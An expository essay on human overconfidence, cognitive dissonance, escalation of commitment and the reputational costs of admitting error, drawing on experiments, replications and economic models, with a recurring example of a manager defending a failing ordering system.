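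Some critics of the persuasion hypothesis still think private self-deception is useful. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that it may have evolved because it benefits the individual directly, not because it helps deceive others. Pinker's thermometer analogy counts against this view, at least where the supposed benefit is motivation.

### Competing for a prize

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) describes an advantage of overconfidence that requires neither weak self-control nor a gullible audience. In its model, two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each claims the prize only if she thinks she is the stronger, but she judges her rival's strength with some error.

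Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 5 in a fight. A weaker individual who claims the prize loses 5 if her rival claims it too, but gains 10 if her rival misjudges her and holds back. She therefore gains on average by claiming it if the rival holds back more than a third of the time. Overconfidence makes people take such chances, and it also stops them from walking away from prizes they would have won.

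Whether overconfidence spreads depends on the value of the prize relative to the cost of fighting for it. In the simplest version of the model, where people misjudge a rival by a fixed amount in either direction, the whole population becomes overconfident once the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost. If the prize is worth between a third of the cost and 1.5 times the cost, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and accurate ones can survive only if errors are small. Below a third, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. When errors vary in size, which is more realistic, the population becomes overconfident if the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost and underconfident if it is worth less. Accurate beliefs are stable only at exactly that threshold.

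Johnson and Fowler's model shows that accurate individuals needn't outcompete overconfident ones, but it handicaps the accurate ones. They claim a prize only if they think they are stronger than their rival, however valuable the prize is. Someone with accurate beliefs who also weighed the value of the prize against the harm from a fight would take the same good risks. Johnson and Fowler show that their overconfident individuals behave as if they made that calculation, and argue that evolution may have favoured the bias because it takes less thought. This is a reason to expect overconfidence in creatures with limited minds, but not a reason for a person who can do the calculation to want it. Johnson and Fowler also warn that the bias may be harmful today in settings such as war, where fighting may have become more damaging relative to what people can win.

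### Who gets the benefit?

Evolution spreads traits that leave more copies of themselves, whether or not anyone benefits. With a prize of 10 and a fight that costs each side 5, Johnson and Fowler's simplest model predicts that everyone will become overconfident. When two rivals are close in strength, an overconfident pair always claims the prize but fights half the time, so together they get 5 on average. An accurate pair also averages 5, because they fight less but sometimes leave the prize unclaimed. When the gap in strength is somewhat larger, the accurate pair stops fighting and gets 10, while the overconfident pair still fights half the time and averages 5. Everyone would do better if all were accurate, but anyone who became accurate alone would do worse. If errors are small, this remains true until the prize is worth six times the cost of a fight.

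The gain from overconfidence can also go to an employer. *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting*, by Gervais, Heaton and Odean, models a firm that hires a manager who dislikes risk and may therefore turn down good projects. A manager who overrates her own judgement sees less risk, so the firm can use smaller bonuses to get her to put effort into investigating projects and to invest. If she has no better offers elsewhere, the firm keeps the whole benefit. If similar firms compete for her, mild overconfidence can leave her better off than a manager who judges herself accurately, because the firms offer her more guaranteed pay.

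Extreme overconfidence always harms the manager. Suppose the furniture company offers her a $20,000 bonus if the ordering system works, in exchange for $10,000 of salary. If she believes the chance of success is 54%, she values the bonus at $10,800 and accepts. The true chance is 44%, which makes the bonus worth $8,800, so on average she loses $1,200 to her employer.

People won over by an inflated belief may later learn the truth. The employers in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment watched each contestant for a few seconds and had no later dealings with them, so they had no chance to hold an exaggeration against them. The manager, however, will face the same directors next year. Suppose her confidence gains her 5 in standing now, but she will lose 12 if the system fails after she vouched for it. At a 44% chance of success, the expected loss is 6.7, so she would do better to sound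 less sure. At an 80% chance, it is only 2.4, which is less than she gains. Sincerity may soften the directors' anger, since people usually forgive a mistake more easily than a lie, but it won't make them trust her next forecast. And if they come to expect exaggeration from everyone, as the debating judges did, they may take ten points off every manager's estimate. Inflated estimates would then gain nothing, and a manager who gave an accurate one would seem to doubt her own project.

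## Defending a past decision after it goes wrong

Even if the directors never saw the auditor's report, the manager would have trouble accepting it, because she argued for the ordering system herself. The best-known explanation for defending such decisions is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that this discomfort, somewhat like hunger, drives people to relieve it.

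### How the theory works

Someone who feels dissonance can change what she does or what she thinks. A smoker who knows smoking is dangerous can stop. The manager can cancel the project, but she can't undo having chosen it, so she can relieve her discomfort about that choice only by changing her beliefs. She might decide the system is better than the auditor thinks, look for reasons the trial was unfair, or tell herself that a few missing orders don't matter much.

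Festinger thought that dissonance depended on how heavily the conflicting beliefs weighed against the supporting ones. Researchers often write this as a ratio:

dissonance = conflicting ÷ (conflicting + supporting)

Suppose the manager's reasons to regret her choice add up to 6 in importance and her reasons to be glad of it add up to 4. Her dissonance is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If she thinks of new excuses worth 2, her dissonance falls to 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, although nothing about the system has changed.

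In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as sorting spools, and then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who weren't asked to tell anyone, −0.05 among those paid $20, and 1.35 among those paid $1. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, while the students who lied for $1 could only feel better by deciding that it was nearly true.

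Other psychologists explained the result without dissonance. According to McGraw Hill's textbook summary *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, Janis and Gilmore held that people who have to defend a position look for arguments in its favour and neglect the rest, much as Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters did. In their view, a very large payment interferes with this by making people suspicious and guilty.

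Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, argued that inconsistency matters mainly when it threatens a person's view of herself as competent and decent. In this version, the students who lied for $1 were uncomfortable because decent people don't mislead strangers for so little. They stood to lose ego utility, as the manager does if the report makes her doubt her own judgement. This version also suggests a remedy, since a person who feels secure about herself in other ways should have less need to defend one bad decision. Claude Steele and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that people changed their attitudes less if they first had a chance to affirm a value they cared about.

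### The flying-saucer group

Festinger's most famous evidence came from outside the laboratory. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21 and would rescue believers by flying saucer the day before. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. The book claimed that the committed members kept their faith and began eagerly seeking publicity, because new converts would reassure them that they had been right.

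In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, some of them recently unsealed, and with flying-saucer magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, sent her prophecy to editors in August 1954. According to the book, apparently nobody printed it, but a saucer magazine did so in September and ran a sequel in October. Also before the flood date, Festinger and Schachter watched followers urge five teenage visitors to accept that they were among the few who would be saved. In their notes, they called this "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

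The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything for the cause and "can't afford to doubt". Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Another observer had gained followers' trust by inventing a prophetic dream, and later faked messages from aliens.

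The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, none of which defends the prophecy or the explanation for its failure. Kelly concludes that "every major claim of the book is false".

Kelly's evidence that the group recruited early and fell apart quickly is strong. It is less clear that its members simply admitted their mistake. Martin had sent her followers into the garden to wait for a saucer, so she was changing her story when she told a magazine that she had never expected a physical rescue. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly sees these remarks as backing down, but people might also say such things to avoid admitting they were wrong. He accepts that members defended the prophecy for several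 days, and that Martin, Laughead and Laughead's wife went on believing in messages from aliens. These three gave up the date but kept the beliefs that had made it plausible. Laughead's speech does sound like dissonance, though Riecken had begged for it.

None of this supports the book's claim that failure makes believers more fervent. Kelly lists four studies of other religious groups whose prophecies failed, and in each, the failure weakened recruitment or belief, or at least did not strengthen them. Some scholars of religion still hold that groups usually survive such failures. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that disappeared, and that two of the five groups that one influential review counted as survivors had collapsed immediately.

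A forum post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that the researchers, as Kelly describes them, fit the theory better than the cult did. Their prediction failed, and they responded by campaigning to spread it. But Kelly argues that they knew their account was false, and if so, they were deceiving others rather than themselves.

Defenders of dissonance theory do not think it depends on one case. After a 2025 *New Yorker* article questioned the theory, the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones complained in reply that the magazine had left out experts' objections. He joked that the article's writer had avoided unwelcome information, as the theory predicts. He and Cindy Harmon-Jones have also argued that many experiments support the theory.

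### The same experiment in 39 laboratories

Many of those experiments use a method called induced compliance, in which people write or say something they disagree with. Typically, students write an essay in favour of an unpopular policy. The researchers remind some of them that they are free to refuse and tell the others to write it. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their own views further towards the essay's position.

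Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on 4,898 students in 19 countries. In most laboratories the essay argued for higher tuition fees. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, wrote about other matters that the university should look into. Most students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how far it changed. These are the averages after exclusions:

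| | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Essay on other matters, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Arguing for the policy raised their support for it by about half a point more than writing about something else did. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

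Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the essay may have created dissonance whether or not students felt free, since those who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted and uncomfortable. Students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments for one side, which requires no discomfort. One result favours this second explanation, because among students who were free to refuse and argued for the policy, those who felt more conflicted ended up supporting it less. If they had changed their minds to relieve the conflict, the more conflicted students would probably have supported the policy more. However, changing their minds may have relieved the conflict before they reported it.

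Three commentaries followed, and the replication team answered them in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). The Harmon-Joneses noted that students who were simply told to write had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would hide any difference between the groups. Pauer and colleagues added that modern consent forms remind everyone that taking part is voluntary. In their reanalysis, students who felt freer ended up more favourable to the policy they had argued for.

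Sleegers and colleagues reply that students with strong opinions may both feel less free when arguing against them and be harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. They also found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, all of which the researchers had interpreted as support for the theory. The Harmon-Joneses' other objections included the stress of the pandemic and a short unrelated task before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues answer that if a brief task can remove the effect, the effect would hardly ever occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always doing something beforehand.

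Vaidis and colleagues agree that their result does not disprove the theory, but the earlier evidence for this effect now looks weak. They collected 104 experiments of the same kind, with a median of 13.5 people per group. The largest had 70 per group, while detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology takes about 86. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. The experiment that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had ten people per group and reported an effect more than five times the usual size. One of Steele and Liu's experiments had six per group. With such small groups, only very large effects reach statistical significance, so if journals mostly publish significant results, many of the published effects will be exaggerated.

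The failure to find an effect of choice matters more to the manager's case than what happened to the saucer group, because the idea that people defend what they freely chose is supposed to explain why she would judge her own project more kindly than one she had inherited. Better evidence for that idea has to come from elsewhere.

### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm reported in 1956 that after people choose between two similar objects, they rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. For half a century, researchers took this as evidence that people justify their choices. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern could appear even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a woman rates two posters equally on a rough scale but slightly prefers the one with the boat. She will probably choose that poster, and her second rating may reflect the preference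 that the first one missed.

Researchers can remove this error by comparing two groups. One group rates the posters, chooses one and then rates them again, while the other rates them twice before choosing. Any preference that the first rating missed affects both groups' second ratings alike, so any extra change in the first group comes from the choice itself. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 studies that corrected for the error and reported in 2021 that choosing still changed preferences, with an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. People therefore seem to grow fonder of what they have chosen, though most of these choices are trivial and have not gone wrong.

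People also look for information that agrees with them. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies in which people could choose between material that supported their opinion or decision and material that opposed it. People preferred the supporting material by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate difference. The preference was stronger on subjects connected with their values, and it reversed when opposing material would help them reach a current goal.

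An honest person may also prefer sources that agree with her because she thinks the others are wrong. That explanation implies that the people surest of their opinions should avoid opposing material most. Hart and colleagues found that confident people were less biased, which suggests that less confident people were protecting a belief they doubted. Many of the 91 studies they reviewed were small and old, so the true effect may be weaker. If the pattern holds for the manager, she is more likely to read a supplier's success stories than other customers' complaints, unless she needs the complaints to fix a specific fault.

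### Putting more money into a failing project

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action one chose earlier. Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976 with 240 business students, who played a company's financial vice president. Half first chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the other half were told that a predecessor had made that choice. All the students then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

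Students who had made a choice that turned out badly gave the same division about $13 million. The other three groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9.5 million on average. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a failure commit more money to justify their original decision.

Replications of Staw's 1976 study have had mixed results. FORRT's page tracking them, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists two. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 people, who instead invested more in more promising projects. FORRT classes the other, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may well increase escalation, but probably less reliably than the 1976 figures suggest.

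There is more evidence that past spending matters, whoever decided on it. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined experiments on sunk costs, meaning money that people have spent and cannot get back. In 62 samples where people decided whether to put more money into a project, higher sunk costs made them keener to continue, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. This means that someone with a large sunk cost has about a 62% chance of being keener to continue than someone with a small one.

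The results varied widely, however. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues, players looking for treasure mostly ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Most of the other studies asked people, often students, to imagine a business decision. Roth and colleagues warn that many results on continuing projects don't separate the effect of sunk costs from other influences. For example, a company that has spent more may also be closer to finishing.

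A larger review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) sorted the causes of escalation into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. It found evidence that responsibility for the first decision contributes to escalation, but that money already spent does too.

### Is she justifying herself?

A person can persist with a failing project for several reasons, and only some of them require her to deceive herself:

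| Explanation | Who should persist | Does it need a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Whoever made the original decision | Usually |
| Loss framing | Anyone who hopes to win back what has gone | No |
| Dislike of waste | Anyone who would feel that stopping wasted the money | No |
| Bias towards action | Anyone to whom going on looks like doing something about the problem | No |
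| Reasonable hope | Anyone with good evidence that the project can recover | No |

Loss framing comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which proposes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the manager has already spent $100,000. If she cancels, she will be $100,000 down. If she goes on, she has a 44% chance of getting it all back and a 56% chance of losing $200,000 in total. On average, going on leaves her $12,000 worse off than canceling. But if losing $200,000 would feel only 1.5 times as bad as losing $100,000, the expected pain of going on is 0.56 × 1.5 = 0.84, against 1 for canceling. So she goes on, even though she judges her chances accurately. If she counted from today instead of from the start of the project, she would see no loss in canceling and would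 probably stop.

A dislike of waste could have the same effect. Hal Arkes reported in 1996 that people sometimes act against their own interests to avoid wasting something. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a recent replication, reproduced the results of two of his three studies. But waste cannot be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people were more likely to persist after putting in effort even when stopping would waste nothing. They were also more likely to persist when a partner had put in the effort, which is hard to explain as justifying their own decision. They persisted more when the partner could see them, too, so some people may keep going to protect their reputation.

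Gilad Feldman and Kin Fai Ellick Wong suggested in 2018 that bad news makes people want to act, whatever the action is. In four experiments that worded the same decision differently, people were more likely to continue when continuing was described as the active choice and stopping as the passive one. The effect was about 0.37 standard deviations. The manager may ask for more money partly because a rescue plan feels like a response to the auditor's report, while cancellation feels like giving up.

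She could also be right to continue. If finishing the system would cost another $10,000 and a working system would bring in $50,000, then at a 44% chance of success, finishing is worth $22,000 on average, more than twice its cost. That holds even if the company has already spent $100,000 and should never have started. Past spending often makes finishing cheaper, so people who persist after spending a lot are not necessarily making a mistake.

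Staw's students may have had reasonable hopes as well. Those who chose a division had just studied the figures and judged it the better prospect, while many who inherited the choice would have picked the other one. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 and found that people who inherited a failing choice they would have made themselves escalated much like those who had made it. On this evidence, apparent self-justification is at least partly a prior opinion that the choice was good. Choosing could also have biased that opinion, since people grow fonder of what they choose, but Staw's design can't separate this bias from the original opinion.

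The manager can check her reasoning by asking what she would do if a colleague had started the project and handed it to her this morning, with the same report and the same costs to finish. If she would cancel it, her reasons for continuing probably have more to do with the past than with the system's prospects.

### What helps people stop

Roth and colleagues recommend that companies train managers to ignore sunk costs, but their results offer little support for this, because people with a business education were not significantly less affected by past spending. Their review also cites evidence that people put less additional money into a failing project when they have to consider other uses for it.

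The most direct remedy, on Staw's theory, is to let someone else decide whether to continue. Staw and two colleagues tested a version of this using nine years of records from 132 Californian banks. Banks whose senior managers had left were more likely to admit that loans had gone bad and write them off. The new managers had not approved those loans, so they had nothing to justify. But they also had a reason to blame losses on their predecessors early, and banks in trouble may replace their managers more often, so the study can't show that the difference came only from having no past decision to defend. Schulz-Hardt's results suggest that a replacement who always liked the project may be no better than the person who started it. The furniture company should therefore ask someone who didn't support the system, though preferably not the colleague whose proposal lost to it.

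Another approach is to set the conditions for stopping before anyone knows the results. The day before the auditor reported, the manager was 70% confident and could work out that a bad report would reduce this to 44%, below the 50% she needed to go on. She could have told the directors then that she would cancel after a bad report. Such a rule makes it harder to excuse a bad report afterwards on the grounds that the trial fell in a busy month, since she would have had to mention that beforehand. It works best if the directors enforce it, because she might find reasons for an exception.

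Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people escalated less when they had set minimum targets in advance and agreed to change course if they missed them. Roth and colleagues cite work by Chip Heath and others in which people with a budget also reduced their commitment as they used it up. But Heath found that people sometimes refuse to go over budget even when finishing would be worth the extra cost. In the example where $10,000 would finish a system worth $22,000 on average, a company with a strict budget would cancel. A rule based on the project's prospects avoids that mistake, but it requires an honest estimate of them.

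Simonson and Staw also reported that people escalated less when they expected to be judged on how carefully they had decided rather than on how things turned out. This is plausible because a manager whom the directors will praise for canceling sensibly has less need for the project to succeed. But according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2021, although they followed the original materials closely. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability instructions, and FORRT lists the replication as a whole as failed. Judging managers on how they decide may still be fairer, since a good decision can turn out badly, but there is little evidence that it makes them abandon failing projects sooner.

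## The public cost of admitting error

Suppose the manager has read the auditor's report and privately accepts it. She still has to decide what to tell the directors, who heard her argue for the ordering system a year ago. She stands to lose face in front of them, meaning her public image of competence and good character. In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the position that others take him to hold.

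Goffman argued that people feel embarrassed or ashamed when news contradicts their public image, and try to restore it. The manager might play down the trial or question the auditor's competence. The people around her will often help, because a scene embarrasses them too. If a director changes the subject when she starts to flounder, the meeting stays pleasant and nobody finds out about the missing orders.

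Being right and appearing right are different goals, although the same behaviour often serves both, since checking the facts helps people avoid being caught in a mistake. The goals conflict when the manager knows something that the directors don't. She has to change course when the evidence changes if she wants to be right, but she can appear right just by keeping the evidence from them.

The need to save face therefore first affects what people say, and a manager can defend a project she knows is failing. But defending it may change what she believes. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' views moved towards a randomly assigned side in 15 minutes, and the manager may have to defend her project for months.

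### When hiding a mistake pays

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, start with a department manager who buys new equipment and soon learns that a different kind would do the same work more cheaply. He refuses to switch, saying that he doesn't want to waste the investment. They explain such refusals by the fact that the manager knows things his employers don't, and switching would reveal that he had chosen badly. If his future pay depends on how able he seems, he may do better to keep the worse equipment. Economists call this a career-concern model, because the manager cares about how his decision will affect his reputation.

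A simple example shows when a manager benefits from staying silent about a mistake. Suppose half of all managers are good at choosing projects. Good managers choose correctly 80% of the time and the others 50%. The directors know these figures but not which kind of manager they have, so they put the chance that she is good at 50%.

Of every 100 managers, 35 chose wrongly, and 10 of those 35 are good managers. If the manager admits that the ordering system was a mistake, the directors will put the chance that she is good at 10 ÷ 35, or about 0.29, which is 0.21 lower than before.

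If she says nothing, she stays at 0.50 unless the truth comes out, which happens with probability r. In that case the directors learn about both the mistake and the silence, and her reputation falls to 0.29 minus an extra penalty, k. She does better to stay silent if:

(1 − r) × 0.500 + r × (0.286 − k) > 0.286

This simplifies to:

k < 0.214 × (1 − r) ÷ r

| Chance that the truth comes out (r) | Silence pays if the extra penalty (k) is below |
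|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 |

If the truth has a 50% chance of coming out, she should stay silent unless the cover-up would damage her reputation as much as the mistake. If the chance is 90%, even a tiny extra penalty makes it better to confess. In the first row, the extra penalty would have to be 0.64, but the directors can't take that much from a reputation that has already fallen to 0.29. Whenever the chance of exposure is below 43%, she does better to stay silent even if exposure would convince them that she is no good at all. They could then deter her from hiding the mistake only with some other penalty, such as dismissal.

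If the directors saw everything she saw, she would gain nothing from hiding the mistake. Experiments by Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, support this part of the theory. Whether one side knew more than the other played a key role in when people escalated their commitment to a past choice. Halac and Kremer similarly argue in *Experimenting with Career Concerns* that a manager who learns about a project privately may put off quitting if recognising the failure would hurt his reputation.

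### Bold at first, stubborn later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model the same concern for reputation in a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants to appear a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, but eventually she becomes too conservative and won't change her investments when new information arrives.

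The figures above help to explain why. A good manager's research leaves her 80% sure of her choice, while a weak manager's leaves her only 50% sure. A weak manager who told the directors that she was 50% sure would reveal that she was weak, so she has a reason to claim 80%. If she changed her mind a year later, the directors would suspect that her research had been poor all along, because good managers choose wrongly only 20% of the time and weak ones 50%. She therefore has a reason to keep claiming 80%, even though she never believed it.

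Prendergast and Stole relate their results to the psychology of cognitive dissonance, and an observer could easily mistake the behavior they describe for dissonance. But the manager in their model can stick to her course without feeling discomfort or holding a false belief. She should change course readily if nobody would find out, whereas someone protecting her opinion of herself would resist even in private.

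### What the directors make of silence

The formula assumes that the directors read nothing into silence, which is often wrong. Suppose half of all projects have had a trial by now and the directors don't know which. Managers whose trials went well announce it. Among 200 managers, 100 are silent because they have had no trial, and 50 of these are good. Another 35 are silent because their trials went badly, and 10 of these are good. So 60 of the 135 silent managers are good, a chance of 0.44 instead of 0.50. If the directors know that every project has had its trial, that chance falls to 0.29, the same as for a manager who confesses. Fixing the date of a report in advance is therefore an easy way to remove the benefit of hiding a bad result.

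The formula also assumes that the directors learn nothing from an admission except that she made a mistake. But recognising a mistake takes skill. Suppose good managers notice and admit nine in ten of their wrong choices, and the others only four in ten. Of the 35 who chose wrongly, 9 good managers and 10 others admit it, so a manager who does has a 0.47 chance of being good. Only one of the 16 who stay silent is good. On these figures, an admission barely harms her reputation, while exposure after silence would lower the directors' estimate of the chance that she is good to 0.06. Silence is the better choice for her only if the chance of exposure is below about 6%.

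How much admitting an error damages someone's reputation depends heavily on whether observers see the admission mainly as evidence of a mistake or also as evidence of good judgement. Experimenters have tested this by showing people someone who turned out to be wrong.

### How observers react

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, surveyed 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists. Each imagined that an independent laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding and had blogged about it. Some imagined a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the rest imagined somebody else's. In the scenario, the scientist whose finding it was then posted either that they seemed to have been wrong or that they still thought the effect was real.

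Participants answered 15 questions about the damage to the scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher was worse. Those who imagined their own work failing expected average damage of 2.87, while those judging someone else gave an average of 2.24. Those judging someone else saw less damage when the scientist admitted the error (2.09) than when the scientist did not (2.38). Those imagining their own failure expected admitting it to make almost no difference overall (2.85 against 2.90).

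The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 may not be entirely due to overestimation. One group predicted what "other scientists" would think and the other reported what they themselves would think, and people may describe themselves as fairer judges than they are. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that participants may have reported what one ought to think. They also recruited many participants through Twitter, which may have attracted supporters of replication. The comparison between admitting error and refusing to admit it is more reliable, because everyone answered the same questions about another person.

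Fetterman's research group has since found the same pattern among non-scientists. According to *Common*, a University of Houston press release by Fickman, the group ran five experiments on how the public sees scientists who were wrong. In one, 500 people read an invented article about a failed replication, and rated the scientist as more trustworthy if he admitted the error than if he refused to or declined to comment. In a separate line of work, students rated professors higher for warmth, competence and teaching if they saw them as more willing to admit mistakes. That result is weaker, since students who already like a professor may assume that she would admit her mistakes.

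Even politicians seem to benefit from admitting error. Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Reputational Impact of Wrongness Admission by a Politician*, ran four studies with 736 people, who read a fictional story in which a politician either admitted a factual error or refused to. In one study the politician was a fictional Republican or Democrat, and in the others he was Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Readers rated the politician who admitted the error as more competent and gave him more support. Neither his party nor their own ideology significantly changed the effect.

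Admitting an old mistake can even make someone more credible. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Want to be credible?* describes an experiment by Taly Reich and Sam Maglio in which people chose between two brands of headphones after reading a review. When the reviewer mentioned having been unhappy with an earlier pair, 93% followed the recommendation, compared with 79% when the reviewer didn't mention it. Mentioning the mistake helped only if it concerned a similar product, which suggests that readers took it as a sign of experience. But the reviewer was by then recommending different headphones and had no current choice to defend.

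### Entrepreneurs who back down

The most detailed study of refusing to back down is *The Self-presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019). It begins with a real contest in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched their businesses to investors, who sometimes contradicted them with facts. Only 20 changed their position. The paper's figures imply that 11 of these 20 reached the final, against 11 of the 64 who stood firm, so those who backed down were about three times as likely to reach it. The paper describes them as 5.87 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Backing down may not have caused the difference, since better-prepared entrepreneurs may also have been more willing to take advice.

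In one experiment, 311 people imagined being investors at a contest where an experienced businessman points out that an entrepreneur has left labour costs out of his profit forecast. Participants rated the entrepreneur's case for advancing at 4.95 out of 7 when he corrected the forecast and 3.45 when he insisted that he had been right. They thought him more intelligent but less confident when he corrected himself.

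Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the job. When 186 people chose between two candidates, one of whom had changed his mind in a debate after seeing contrary evidence, 73% preferred him as an engineer but only 49% as a motivational speaker. The manager's job falls somewhere between these two, because her directors want both sound forecasts and someone who can lead a project.

John and colleagues also asked whether people foresee these reactions. Participants took a position on why an indigenous community in Chile had refused a company's offers for its land, read evidence against their position, and predicted how others would see them if they did or didn't change it. A separate group judged people in the same situation. The table shows the effect of changing position on a seven-point scale:

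| | What people predicted | How observers judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | +0.65 | +1.36 |
| Perceived confidence | −1.10 | −0.93 |

As John and colleagues stress, people correctly predicted that admitting an error would make someone look more intelligent but less confident. However, they expected only about half of the actual gain in perceived intelligence and slightly overestimated the loss in perceived confidence. On these figures, people who admit an error seem to expect a net loss in how others see them, while observers see a net gain.

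John and colleagues think people refuse to change their position mainly to save face, and tested this by varying the size of the audience. Of 816 participants, 56.3% changed their position when one stranger would evaluate them, and 50.6% when 20 would. The evidence is weak. If the groups were about the same size, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The paper's significance test seems to apply to only one of two payment groups, and the coefficients imply that audience size made no difference in the other. Because every participant had an audience of at least one stranger, the experiment also can't show what people would do if nobody could find out.

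Francesca Gino co-authored this research. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University asked for the retraction of four of her other articles, citing concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a website that asked everyone who had published with her where the data came from. All three of her co-authors on this paper replied, and the site lists three studies for it, crediting her with collecting data for none of them. But the paper reports five studies, so the entry may not cover them all, and the site publishes the answers without checking them. The replies give no reason to distrust the paper, and its main finding agrees with those of Fetterman's group, which worked independently.

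### Mistakes that nobody has noticed

In nearly all these experiments, the observers already know about the error. They read that the replication failed or that the forecast left out labour costs, and then compare someone who admits it with someone who doesn't. In the formula, r is 1, and the experiments show that k is above zero. This result is useful to a manager whose directors have read the report, but of little use to one who can hide it from them.

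A fair test of staying silent would include a third group of observers who never hear about the error. They would presumably rate the scientist highest. Researchers rarely include such a group because the answer seems obvious, but the manager hopes her directors will be in that group. So the findings don't contradict the career-concern models. They suggest that people should admit errors that others have found or probably will find, and leave open whether people benefit from admitting the rest.

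People are sometimes better off not admitting an error. In the 1970s Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that onlookers thought less of people who were persuaded in a short argument, although the persuaders thought better of them. John and colleagues reconcile this with their own results in an experiment on the death penalty. When the question was whether the evidence shows that it deters crime, participants thought people who changed their answer after reading a study had better judgement than people who didn't (4.72 against 3.81 out of 7). When the question asked for a personal opinion and the only challenge was that someone else disagreed, participants thought those who changed their answer had worse judgement (3.74 against 4.60). In both cases, they saw people who changed their minds as less confident.

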